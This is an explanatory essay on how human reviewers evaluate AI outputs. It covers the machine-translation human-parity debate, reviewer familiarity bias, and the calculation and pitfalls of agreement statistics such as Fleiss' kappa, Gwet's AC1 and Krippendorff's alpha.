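In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology to rank a professional human translation against Microsoft's and Google's machine translations. The reviewers went through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after the current one. For articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 ahead of Microsoft's on a scale calculated from the rankings.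 The researchers put it only 0.38 ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Toral and colleagues conclude that people without translation training overlook subtle differences and so are more lenient towards machine translations. They cite an earlier project in 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and rarely tried to correct them. The professionals in their own study also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, although both figures are low. But five people are too few to separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, for example, while one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English.

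The choice of texts also mattered. About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations from English, which the system had to translate back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier for a machine to translate. On these sentences, Toral and colleagues' reviewers ranked the machine slightly above the human translator, though the difference was not significant.

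Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found a similar pattern. The online workers scored the human translation about 5 points out of 100 higher on articles originally written in Chinese, a statistically significant difference, but no higher on the others. So these workers could see some difference in quality, but averaging in the easier texts hid it. Their lack of expertise therefore can't fully explain the parity result.

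*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) used only professional translators as reviewers and only articles originally written in Chinese. The translators chose between a human and a machine translation of either a single sentence or a whole article. One group saw the Chinese text and judged accuracy, while the other saw only the English and judged how well it read.

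| Judgement | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Whole article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Single sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Whole article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even professionals showed no significant preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences. They preferred the human version only when they saw the whole article. In one article, the machine translated the name of an app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", while the human translator used "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Each of the machine's last two versions looks reasonable alone, and even an expert reviewer can't notice an inconsistency with sentences they can't see.

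Subject knowledge may also have biased some of these judgements. The translators who could read the Chinese original rated the machine's output more favourably than those who saw only English. Läubli and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that most of the first group were native speakers of Chinese and may have found a literal translation more natural because it followed Chinese patterns. If so, the knowledge that lets someone check a translation can also make them overlook its faults.

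The two teams later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing who had produced them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's and 81 of the professional's. The paper also reports that an English-to-Czech system beat the human translation in the field's annual competition in 2018. The same system scored significantly below the human translation in 2019, when the organisers used only original texts and let reviewers see the surrounding document.

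Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had few reviewers and that only one reviewer counted errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared reviewers on a much larger scale. Professional translators who marked errors in full documents ranked the systems quite differently from crowd workers, and clearly preferred human translations.

These results describe systems that are now old. In the 2026 study by Zouhar and colleagues, professional translators who scored whole paragraphs rated several AI systems' translations into Japanese above a professional's. But the weakness in the 2018 evaluation still matters, probably more than before, because obvious errors disappear first as systems improve, and finding the rest takes more knowledge and context.

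Experts are not always the right reviewers. If the claim is that patients can understand a leaflet, patients should judge it, because a doctor may not notice which words are confusing. But patients can't judge whether the leaflet's advice is correct, however many of them take part. The bilingual workers in 2018 were a reasonable panel for finding out whether ordinary readers would see a difference between two sentences, but a poor one for finding out whether a difference existed.

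### When reviewers remember the answer

Familiarity with the material can distort ratings even when every reviewer is an expert. Läubli and colleagues didn't want anyone to judge the same text both as single sentences and as a whole article, because a translator who had read the article would already know each sentence's context. When they found an accidental overlap, they discarded four translators' sentence ratings, half of all those collected.

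Hassan and colleagues were less strict about this. To check how much their result varied with the reviewers, they ran the evaluation three times on the same sentences, but with nearly all the same workers each time. These repeats can show whether the workers were consistent, but not whether other workers would have agreed. The workers may also have remembered some of the sentences, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

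A remembered answer can also change the standard a reviewer applies. Hassan and colleagues cite an earlier translation competition in which reviewers scored translations more strictly against a reference translation than against the original text. They chose not to show a reference for this reason. A reviewer who remembers how the hospital fixed an alert has a similar reference, but nobody can remove it. The human suggestion may match that fix exactly, while an equally good AI suggestion may look like a deviation from it.

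This could have happened with the Vanderbilt alerts, but there is no evidence that it did. In the programme that produced the human suggestions, 24 physicians and informatics specialists discussed possible improvements with the people affected, then made and tested the changes. A colleague could therefore have heard about a change without having suggested it. Liu and colleagues recruited some of their reviewers from the same hospital, but they don't say in the main text whether any had worked on these alerts.

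It is worth knowing, because a panel's mix of reviewers can decide its result. Suppose that reviewers who know an alert's history prefer the human suggestions by 1.0 points on a five-point scale, and that reviewers who don't know it have no preference. A panel of five would then report very different gaps depending on who was in it:

four familiar reviewers: (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.8

one familiar reviewer: (1 × 1.0 + 4 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.2

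The first panel seems to show a clear advantage for people and the second almost none, although the suggestions are identical. The gap in usefulness in Liu and colleagues' study was also 0.8, but without a record of how familiar the reviewers were with the material, we can't tell whether familiarity caused any of it.

Neither 0.8 nor 0.2 is the "true" gap in this example. The familiar reviewers' preference for the human suggestions is good evidence about what will work at the hospital if it comes from knowing that the hospital has no reliable record of a condition that ChatGPT suggested using, but not if they are just used to the human suggestions.

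One way to separate knowledge from memory is to give all reviewers the relevant local facts before they rate, such as which conditions the record system can identify. If familiar and unfamiliar reviewers then give similar ratings, the earlier difference between them was probably due to knowledge. If familiar reviewers still prefer the human suggestions, habit or recognition becomes more likely, although they may also know something relevant that the supplied facts left out.

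### Recording and reporting familiarity

Many evaluations use familiarity to choose reviewers. Dong, Li and Lin (2026), in *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation*, compared research proposals from seven AI methods on 24 topics. They recruited 12 reviewers from their own academic network, mostly PhD students, all with at least two relevant publications. They assigned three reviewers to each topic, matching them by research area and, where possible, requiring at least moderate self-reported familiarity with the topic.

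Matching reviewers to topics they know is sensible, since a reviewer who doesn't know the topic can't say whether an idea is new. But it also makes reviewers more likely to know the specific papers behind some of the tasks. Half of the topics came from a benchmark in which each task is based on a real paper that reviewers weren't supposed to see or look up. A specialist might already have read that paper, and might then prefer whichever proposal came closest to it. Dong and colleagues' main scores are averages over all 72 sets of judgements, so readers can't tell from them whether this happened.

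It would be better to record familiarity for each suggestion or case, as Si and colleagues did for research ideas, and to ask about each kind of familiarity separately. If asked "How familiar are you with this?", one reviewer could think of immunology and another of last year's meeting about the alert. To avoid this, a study could ask whether reviewers treat such patients, whether they have ever worked on or discussed this alert, and how often they write with a chatbot.

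If reviewers know that the AI suggestions are new, asking "Have you seen this suggestion before?" just before they rate it prompts them to work out the source, because any suggestion they have seen before must have come from a human. Researchers can ask about the alerts during recruitment and about individual suggestions after all the ratings are in.

Researchers can then report the gap between AI and human suggestions at each level of familiarity, with the number of reviewers and ratings behind it. In the panel with four familiar reviewers, the result for unfamiliar reviewers comes from one person, who may be unusual in other ways. Ideally, each reviewer knows some of the alerts but not others. If someone has worked on three of the seven, researchers can compare that person's ratings on those three with their ratings on the other four, so that a reviewer's general harshness doesn't affect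 the result. Those three alerts may also be harder to improve than the others, so researchers need ratings of the same alerts from people who haven't worked on them. Boudreau and colleagues made both adjustments in their grant experiment. With only five reviewers and seven alerts, the result would still be rough, but it could reveal a difference as large as the one in the example.

People who wrote, edited or approved any of the suggestions shouldn't rate that set. They know the source of their own work even if the form hides it, and they have a stake in how it compares. In a small hospital, this may exclude the only people who understand the alert system. They can still check facts for the panel, such as whether a drug is already on the list.

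## How Fleiss' kappa is calculated and when it misleads

The simplest measure of agreement between reviewers is *observed agreement*, the share of reviewer pairs who gave the same suggestion the same category. If three of five reviewers accept a suggestion and two reject it, three of the ten possible pairs agree on accepting and one agrees on rejecting, so observed agreement on that suggestion is 4/10, or 0.40.

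However, reviewers who aren't paying attention also agree some of the time. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of suggestions at random. They both accept a given suggestion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they agree 82% of the time. If they each accept half at random, they agree 50% of the time, and if they choose at random among five equally likely categories, 20%. The 71% agreement between GDPval's experts is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance agreement.

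Kappa statistics subtract *chance agreement*, which is the agreement reviewers would reach if they used each category as often as they did, but without regard to what the suggestion said:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which the reviewers' agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

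### The formula

The statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two reviewers in 1971. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, restates it in a form that is easy to follow step by step. Suppose there are N suggestions, n reviewers judge each one, and nᵢⱼ of them put suggestion i in category j. Agreement on suggestion i is

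Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Each of the nᵢⱼ reviewers who chose category j agrees with nᵢⱼ − 1 others, which gives nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) agreements. The sign Σⱼ means adding these up over all categories, and n(n − 1) is what the total would be if everyone agreed. For the suggestion with three acceptances and two rejections, Pᵢ is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.40 as before. Observed agreement, Pₒ, is the average of Pᵢ over the N suggestions.

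For chance agreement, Fleiss used the share of all ratings that fell in each category:

pⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢⱼ ÷ (N × n)

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

Two ratings drawn at random both fall in category j with probability pⱼ × pⱼ. Summing this over all categories gives Pₑ, the probability that the two ratings match. Fleiss' kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement.

The better-known Cohen's kappa, from 1960, has the same form but works only for two reviewers and calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own rates. Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of suggestions and the other 40%, and they agree on 60%. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.44, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Fleiss' method pools the two rates into 60%, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, and kappa is 0.17. Fleiss' kappa is lower because it fully counts a difference in leniency as disagreement. Zapf,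 Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, point out that Fleiss extended an older statistic, Scott's pi, and that the name "Fleiss' kappa" is a misnomer.

The formula requires the same number of reviewers for every suggestion, but because the rates are pooled, they don't have to be the same people. Five physicians could judge the vaccine alert and five others the nausea alert.

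### Two panels with the same observed agreement

Suppose five reviewers each accept or reject ten suggestions, which receive 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 acceptances. A second panel of five reviewers judges ten other suggestions, which receive 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 acceptances.

| Acceptances out of five | Agreement on the suggestion | Suggestions, first panel | Suggestions, second panel |
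|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |

In both panels, four suggestions have an agreement of 1.00, four have 0.60 and two have 0.40, so observed agreement is 0.72. In the first panel, 25 of the 50 ratings are acceptances:

chance agreement = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50

kappa = (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.44

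In the second panel, 42 of the 50 ratings are acceptances:

chance agreement = 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

kappa = (0.72 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73) = −0.04

So the second panel agrees slightly less than expected by chance, although its members agreed as often as the first panel's did. This is the *prevalence effect*: when one category is much more common than the others, kappa can be very low even though observed agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990, as cited in *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*. It occurs because the denominator of kappa is the amount by which random ratings would fall short of perfect agreement, which is 0.50 for the first panel but only 0.27 for the second. Both panels fall 0.28 short, which is about half the chance level for the first panel and slightly more than the chance level for the second.

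The effect is common in evaluations of AI, because most of what current systems write is acceptable. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two reviewers scored the output of a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. They gave the form of the summaries the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), pairs of reviewers judged nearly all of a system's outputs correct, and Cohen's kappa was 0.000 wherever one of them gave the same answer every time. The zero follows from how Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement. If one reviewer accepts everything and the other accepts 90%, they agree 90% of the time, and chance agreement is also 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 90%.

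### Whether the low figure is wrong

Gwet considers kappa defective in these cases. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 people and they disagree about the other seven, so they agree on 94.4% of people, but the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) also describes kappa's estimates in such cases as biased.

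Gwet's better argument is that kappa can change even when the reviewers' skill doesn't. Suppose each of two reviewers judges both good and bad suggestions correctly 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82% of the time, however many of the suggestions are good. If half are good, kappa is 0.64. If 95% are good, it is 0.25. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that the reviewers were careless or badly trained.

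But their ratings are less informative in the second case. When 95% of the suggestions are good, each reviewer rejects 4.5% of the set correctly and 9.5% by mistake, so if one reviewer's rejections decided which suggestions to drop, about two thirds of those dropped would be good. In Gwet's own example, the two raters together judged that seven people lacked the trait, but they didn't agree on any of the seven. If the purpose was to find people who lacked the trait, a kappa near zero describes the raters' agreement fairly.

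The same defence applies to the second panel above. If every reviewer accepted each suggestion with probability 0.84 without reading it, ten suggestions would on average include 4.2 with five acceptances, 4.0 with four and 1.5 with three. The actual counts are 4, 4 and 2. By contrast, random ratings at the first panel's acceptance rate would rarely produce its four unanimous verdicts out of ten.

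Kappa behaves this way because of what it measures. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) explains that Scott's pi is algebraically equivalent to a form of intraclass correlation. Kappa of this kind therefore measures roughly how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between suggestions. If the suggestions are all about equally good, there is little such variation, so kappa can be low even when the reviewers are excellent.

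The second panel may have read carefully and found ten good suggestions, or it may have approved everything without much thought, and kappa can't distinguish the two. Adding deliberately bad suggestions would help, as Hassan and colleagues did with damaged translations. Researchers should then leave those out when they calculate agreement on the real suggestions, because including them can raise kappa. If the second panel unanimously rejected ten added absurd suggestions, kappa for all 20 would be 0.71, even though the panel's judgments of the original ten hadn't changed.

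Choosing a balanced sample has a similar effect. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to mark automatically written customer-service workflows, then checked its verdicts by hand. To remove the prevalence effect, they picked 50 workflows that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. This is a sensible way to test whether people can tell valid workflows from invalid ones. But the judge passed up to 89% of the full system's workflows, so the kappa of 0.82 between the two human reviewers would probably have been lower on an ordinary sample.

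### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed another statistic, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance agreement. Gwet assumes that reviewers agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess only some of the time. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings are spread. With two categories and a share p of acceptances, the estimate is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when reviewers accept half the suggestions and 0 when they accept all or none. A guess leads to agreement half the time, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). For q categories, the formula becomes

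Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ (q − 1)

For the first panel, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50, the same as before. For the second, it is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.27, which gives an AC1 of (0.72 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27), or 0.62. A third option, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, fixes chance agreement at 0.50 for any two-category task.

| Statistic | Chance agreement, first panel | Result | Chance agreement, second panel | Result |
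|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

By AC1, the second panel agrees better than the first. By kappa, it doesn't agree at all.

Gwet tested AC1 with simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time, in a population where 95% of people had the trait. Kappa came out 32% to 39% too low on average, and AC1 less than 1% too low. But the test favours AC1 because it shares AC1's assumption that raters either know the right answer or toss a fair coin. Real reviewers can be careless in other ways. If five people each accept 84% of suggestions at random, Gwet's formula gives an AC1 of about 0.63, slightly more than the second panel's. At 95%, it gives about 0.90. To know whether the reviewers used their judgement, a reader needs to rule out a habit of accepting nearly everything as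 well as guessing, although Gwet could reply that such a habit is not a guess.

AC1 also changes with the mix of suggestions. For the two reviewers who are right 90% of the time, it rises from 0.64 when half the suggestions are good to 0.76 when 95% are, while kappa falls.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Vach and Gerke, who stress that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated and doesn't repair the original estimate. This seems right. Researchers who want to claim that reviewers could tell better suggestions from worse ones need something like kappa. AC1 is more useful for showing that a low kappa comes from lopsided ratings rather than frequent disagreement, although observed agreement and the share of acceptances show that with fewer assumptions. The worst option is to calculate several statistics and report the highest. In *A comparison of Cohen’s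 Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76, so reporting AC1 instead of kappa would move their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

### Near-perfect agreement on treatment plans

*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the statistics can diverge on real suggestions. People with body dysmorphic disorder are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice or can't see. In exposure therapy, they work through a hierarchy, a list of exercises ordered from easier to harder situations. GPT-5 wrote ten-step hierarchies for 72 invented patients, and specialists wrote them for 18 of the same patients. Three other specialists rated all 90 hierarchies from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity,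 variability, safety and overall quality. The raters believed that trainees had written the hierarchies.

On each criterion, between 95.6% and 99.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers had planned to report an ICC but found it uninterpretable because the scores were so close to the top of the scale. They instead used AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales that gives partial credit for near agreement. AC2 ranged from 0.86 for variability to 0.98 for safety, which they describe as almost perfect agreement.

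The study also gives enough detail to check whether the reviewers agreed on which hierarchies were less safe. Of the 270 safety ratings, 243 were 5s. The other 27 were spread over 26 hierarchies, so only one hierarchy was rated below 5 by two reviewers. Scattering 27 lower scores at random would typically give two or three hierarchies more than one. If each rating is treated as either "5" or "below 5", Fleiss' kappa is −0.07. For variability it is −0.18, though this may partly be because some reviewers habitually gave 4s and others 5s.

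The safety ratings were not just noise. Hierarchies for patients with no insight, who are fully convinced that the flaw is real, received clearly lower safety scores than the others, whether GPT-5 or the specialists wrote them. Lower scores were therefore associated with the type of patient, even though different reviewers hardly ever gave them to the same hierarchy. Perhaps one reviewer marked these hierarchies down and the other two didn't.

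An AC2 of 0.98 is good evidence that these three specialists rarely saw a serious safety problem, but it doesn't show that they could have picked the safer of two plans. That weakens the study's comparison between GPT-5 and the specialists, because finding no difference means little if the ratings barely distinguish the plans. The only significant difference was on variability, where the specialists' plans scored higher and reviewers had used the top score least.

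Agreement also can't reveal a fault that the rating criteria don't cover. Of the reviewers' 43 comments, 30 were about exercises that were too hard or too easy for the patient. One of GPT-5's plans, for example, had a 15-year-old with no insight attend a large social event without makeup for at least an hour. None of the five criteria covered whether the difficulty suited the patient, so the nearly unanimous scores didn't reflect this problem. Of the 14 comments that a plan was too hard, 13 concerned GPT-5's plans, which Jonathan and colleagues take as a sign that the specialists judged difficulty better. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 wrote 80% of the plans and would have received about 11 of the 14 comments even if it judged difficulty equally well.

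### Categories, ordered scales and missing ratings

Researchers make several other choices that change the result, often without explaining them.

The number of categories affects kappa. Researchers might, for example, count ratings of 4 and 5 on a five-point usefulness scale as "useful". Merging categories never lowers observed agreement, but it raises chance agreement too. According to *Measurement in Health and Disease*, kappa tends to rise when researchers merge neighbouring points on an ordered scale, because most mistakes are between neighbours. It tends to fall when the mistakes are unrelated to the true category. Merging can also create a prevalence effect. On the criterion where 269 of the 270 ratings of hierarchies were 4 or 5, combining those two scores would give an observed agreement of 99% and a kappa of about zero. It is better to choose the cut-off before seeing the ratings,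 since a team that tries several can nearly always find one that looks good.

Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of ratings, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer samples, including a marker of how fast the tumour was growing, recorded on a ten-level scale. Agreement on this marker was 0.20 when they treated the levels as unordered and 0.81 when they took the order into account. When they reduced the scale to two categories, it was 0.66. A reader who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how well the pathologists agreed.

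Statistics for ordered scales avoid this by giving partial credit when scores are close. Weighted kappa, which compares two reviewers, penalizes disagreements in proportion to the distance between their scores (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). Weighting doesn't remove the prevalence effect, though. In *From Judgments to Issues*, kappa for the form of the summaries was −0.11 with both linear and quadratic weights.

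For larger panels, the usual choice is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For ordered or numerical scales, researchers can define disagreement by distance, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. With unordered categories and no missing ratings, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is 0.45 for the first panel above and −0.02 for the second, and it differs slightly from kappa because it adjusts for the limited number of ratings. The prevalence effect distorts alpha as much as it does kappa.

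Alpha's main practical advantage is that it can use any suggestion with at least two ratings. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for each suggestion, so researchers normally have to discard every suggestion that someone skipped. If half the ratings are missing at random, a suggestion meant for five reviewers has only a 3% chance of being complete. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of their simulated ratings at random, Fleiss' kappa was 24% to 26% too low on average, while alpha was off by less than 1%. Both were accurate when a tenth of the ratings were missing.

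These simulations assume that missing ratings are unrelated to the suggestions. But reviewers may skip the suggestions they find hard, which are probably also the ones they would disagree about. Measured agreement would then be too high whichever statistic the researchers used.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that scores from different agreement measures aren't always comparable, because the measures rest on different assumptions. A paper that reports "agreement of 0.7" needs to specify the statistic, the categories, whether the order of the categories counted, and how missing ratings were handled. Zhang (2025), in *The Oracle and The Prism*, had 30 graduate students rate AI-written explanations of film and business recommendations on three five-point scales, and reports a single Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for two datasets and six systems. If Zhang calculated it in the standard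 way, a 4 against a 5 counted as complete disagreement, and 0.75 would be remarkably high. If not, the statistic isn't Fleiss' kappa. Pooling good and bad systems can also raise kappa, because it adds easy distinctions, as the ten absurd suggestions did.

### How much a kappa could vary

Kappa is very imprecise when there are few suggestions. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, put the minimum number of cases for weighted kappa at 20 to 100, depending on how many points the scale has. Many panels judge fewer cases than that. In Iyer and colleagues' check, only 22 of the 100 workflows were labelled by both reviewers, who agreed on 20 of them. One more disagreement would have reduced their kappa from 0.82 to about 0.73.

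Zapf and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly resampling the data. For the first panel above, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw ten suggestions at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear two or three times and others not at all. Each keeps its full set of five ratings.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set, including its chance agreement.
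3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining results is the 95% interval.

The first panel's kappa of 0.44 has an interval of about 0.1 to 0.7, so the true agreement could be barely above chance or quite strong. For Iyer and colleagues' 22 workflows, the interval would be roughly 0.5 to 1.

Some software still uses an older formula, which gives a narrower interval of 0.24 to 0.64 for the first panel. That formula is valid only for testing whether the true kappa is zero. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, where the true values ranged from 0.40 to 0.93, intervals of this kind contained the true value much less often than they should have. For one measure in the breast cancer samples, kappa was 0.62, and the older method gave an interval of 0.54 to 0.71, while the bootstrap gave 0.42 to 0.78. Even the bootstrap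 is only approximate for ten suggestions, because its intervals were slightly too narrow with 50 items and became accurate at around 200.

Resampling suggestions also shows only how much the result depends on which suggestions were in the set. The same five reviewers appear in every resample, so the interval doesn't show how well five other people would agree, or how the panel would treat kinds of suggestion it never saw. The second panel's interval is fairly narrow, at −0.17 to 0.09, but every resample is drawn from the same ten well-liked suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the panel would have unanimously rejected a bad one.

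## What moderate agreement does and does not show

The first panel's kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" agreement on the scale that researchers quote most often, which comes from a statistical methods paper, *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). In that paper's worked example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the scale beside a slightly adapted version that Altman published in 1991.

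| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, which both count as "fair". Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa so that they could describe such results consistently. They called the divisions between ranges "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing this one example. Nothing in the paper suggests that a rise in kappa from 0.40 to 0.41 makes ratings fit for a new purpose.

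Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a much stricter standard for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories and then look for relationships between them. He asked for at least 0.8, and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to his remark that correlations tended not to be significant below that level of reliability. This makes sense, because random error weakens correlations. A true correlation of 0.50 between two variables appears as about 0.40 when both have a reliability of 0.8, but as only 0.22 when both are at 0.44.

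Krippendorff's threshold has a better justification, but one that applies to a particular use of the data. Agreement of 0.44 might be enough for a different use, such as an evaluation that averages five ratings of each suggestion and compares two sources. A hospital that wants one physician to approve each change to an alert would need much higher agreement.

Labels also don't show how uncertain a kappa is. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* points out that a kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" on all the well-known scales, yet isn't significantly different from zero if two people sorted only ten items into two categories. It recommends using the highest label that the true value reaches with at least 95% probability. By a rough calculation, there is only about a 93% probability that the first panel's true kappa is above 0.20, so its agreement would be "slight" under this rule.

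### Better than chance

The first panel's interval lies above zero. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives zero as the value for observers who can't distinguish the items or who assign values at random. So the panel's reviewers were, to some extent, responding to the same thing in the suggestions.

Better-than-chance agreement is a real finding, although it would be surprising if five specialists did no better. Moderate agreement can also be hard to achieve. If the choices were evenly split and there were no ties, the 71% agreement in GDPval would be a kappa of about 0.42, and the 56.1% that Si and colleagues report for research ideas would be only about 0.12.

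Kappa can't show what the reviewers responded to. It might be the quality of the suggestions, their length, or a style that gives away the source.

### Single verdicts

A moderate kappa doesn't make each of the panel's verdicts dependable. Two of the first panel's ten verdicts were decided by three votes to two, with one suggestion passing and the other failing. Replacing one reviewer could have reversed either verdict.

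A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often a second panel of five would reverse the first panel's verdicts. It assumes that each suggestion has its own acceptance rate among all reviewers of this kind, and that these rates vary as much as a kappa of 0.44 implies. The second panel would then reverse about 4% of unanimous verdicts, 17% of four-to-one verdicts, and 38% of three-to-two verdicts. One or two of the ten verdicts would probably change.

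Two of ChatGPT's suggestions for the Vanderbilt alerts averaged at least 3 for acceptance. One of them, an exclusion for patients in palliative care, averaged 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6. If one reviewer had scored it two points lower, the average would have been 2.8, and Liu and colleagues would have reported one acceptable suggestion instead of two.

### The average of several reviewers

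A panel's average rating is more reliable than the individual ratings, because the reviewers' separate errors partly cancel out. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the size of the improvement. Researchers sometimes mistakenly dismiss the average because individual reviewers agree only moderately.

Suppose each rating is the sum of two parts: the suggestion's own level, which is what it would average over very many reviewers, and an error specific to that rating. Let T be the variance of the levels across suggestions and E the variance of the errors, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The reliability of one reviewer, r, is the share of the variation that comes from the suggestions:

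r = T ÷ (T + E)

Averaging k reviewers doesn't change T. It divides the error variance by k, provided that the errors are independent:

reliability of the average = T ÷ (T + E/k)

If we measure in units that make T + E equal to 1, then T is r and E is 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For five reviewers with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.44, the formula gives 2.20 ÷ 2.76, or 0.80. Two reviewers would give 0.61, three 0.70 and ten 0.89. Because Fleiss' kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, the formula also applies, at least approximately, to the share of reviewers who accept a suggestion. The first panel's reliability can therefore be "moderate" or at the top of "substantial", depending on whether the figure describes one reviewer or the average of five.

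The same formula can be turned round to find what a panel's figure implies for one reviewer:

r = reliability of the average ÷ [k − (k − 1) × reliability of the average]

Liu and colleagues' ICC of 0.86 is for the mean of five reviewers, which implies an ICC of about 0.55 (0.86 ÷ 1.56) for one reviewer. The fair comparison with the panel that had a kappa of 0.44 is therefore 0.55 with 0.44 for single reviewers, or 0.86 with 0.80 for the mean of five. Comparing 0.86 directly with 0.44 would overstate the difference in agreement between the panels.

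Even 0.55 may overstate how much the reviewers agreed on which suggestions were better, which is the question that matters most. Liu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.87, but with 65 suggestions and five reviewers, it should be roughly 0.79 to 0.91. The narrower interval would make sense if they had treated the eight ratings of each suggestion as separate items, giving 520 items instead of 65.

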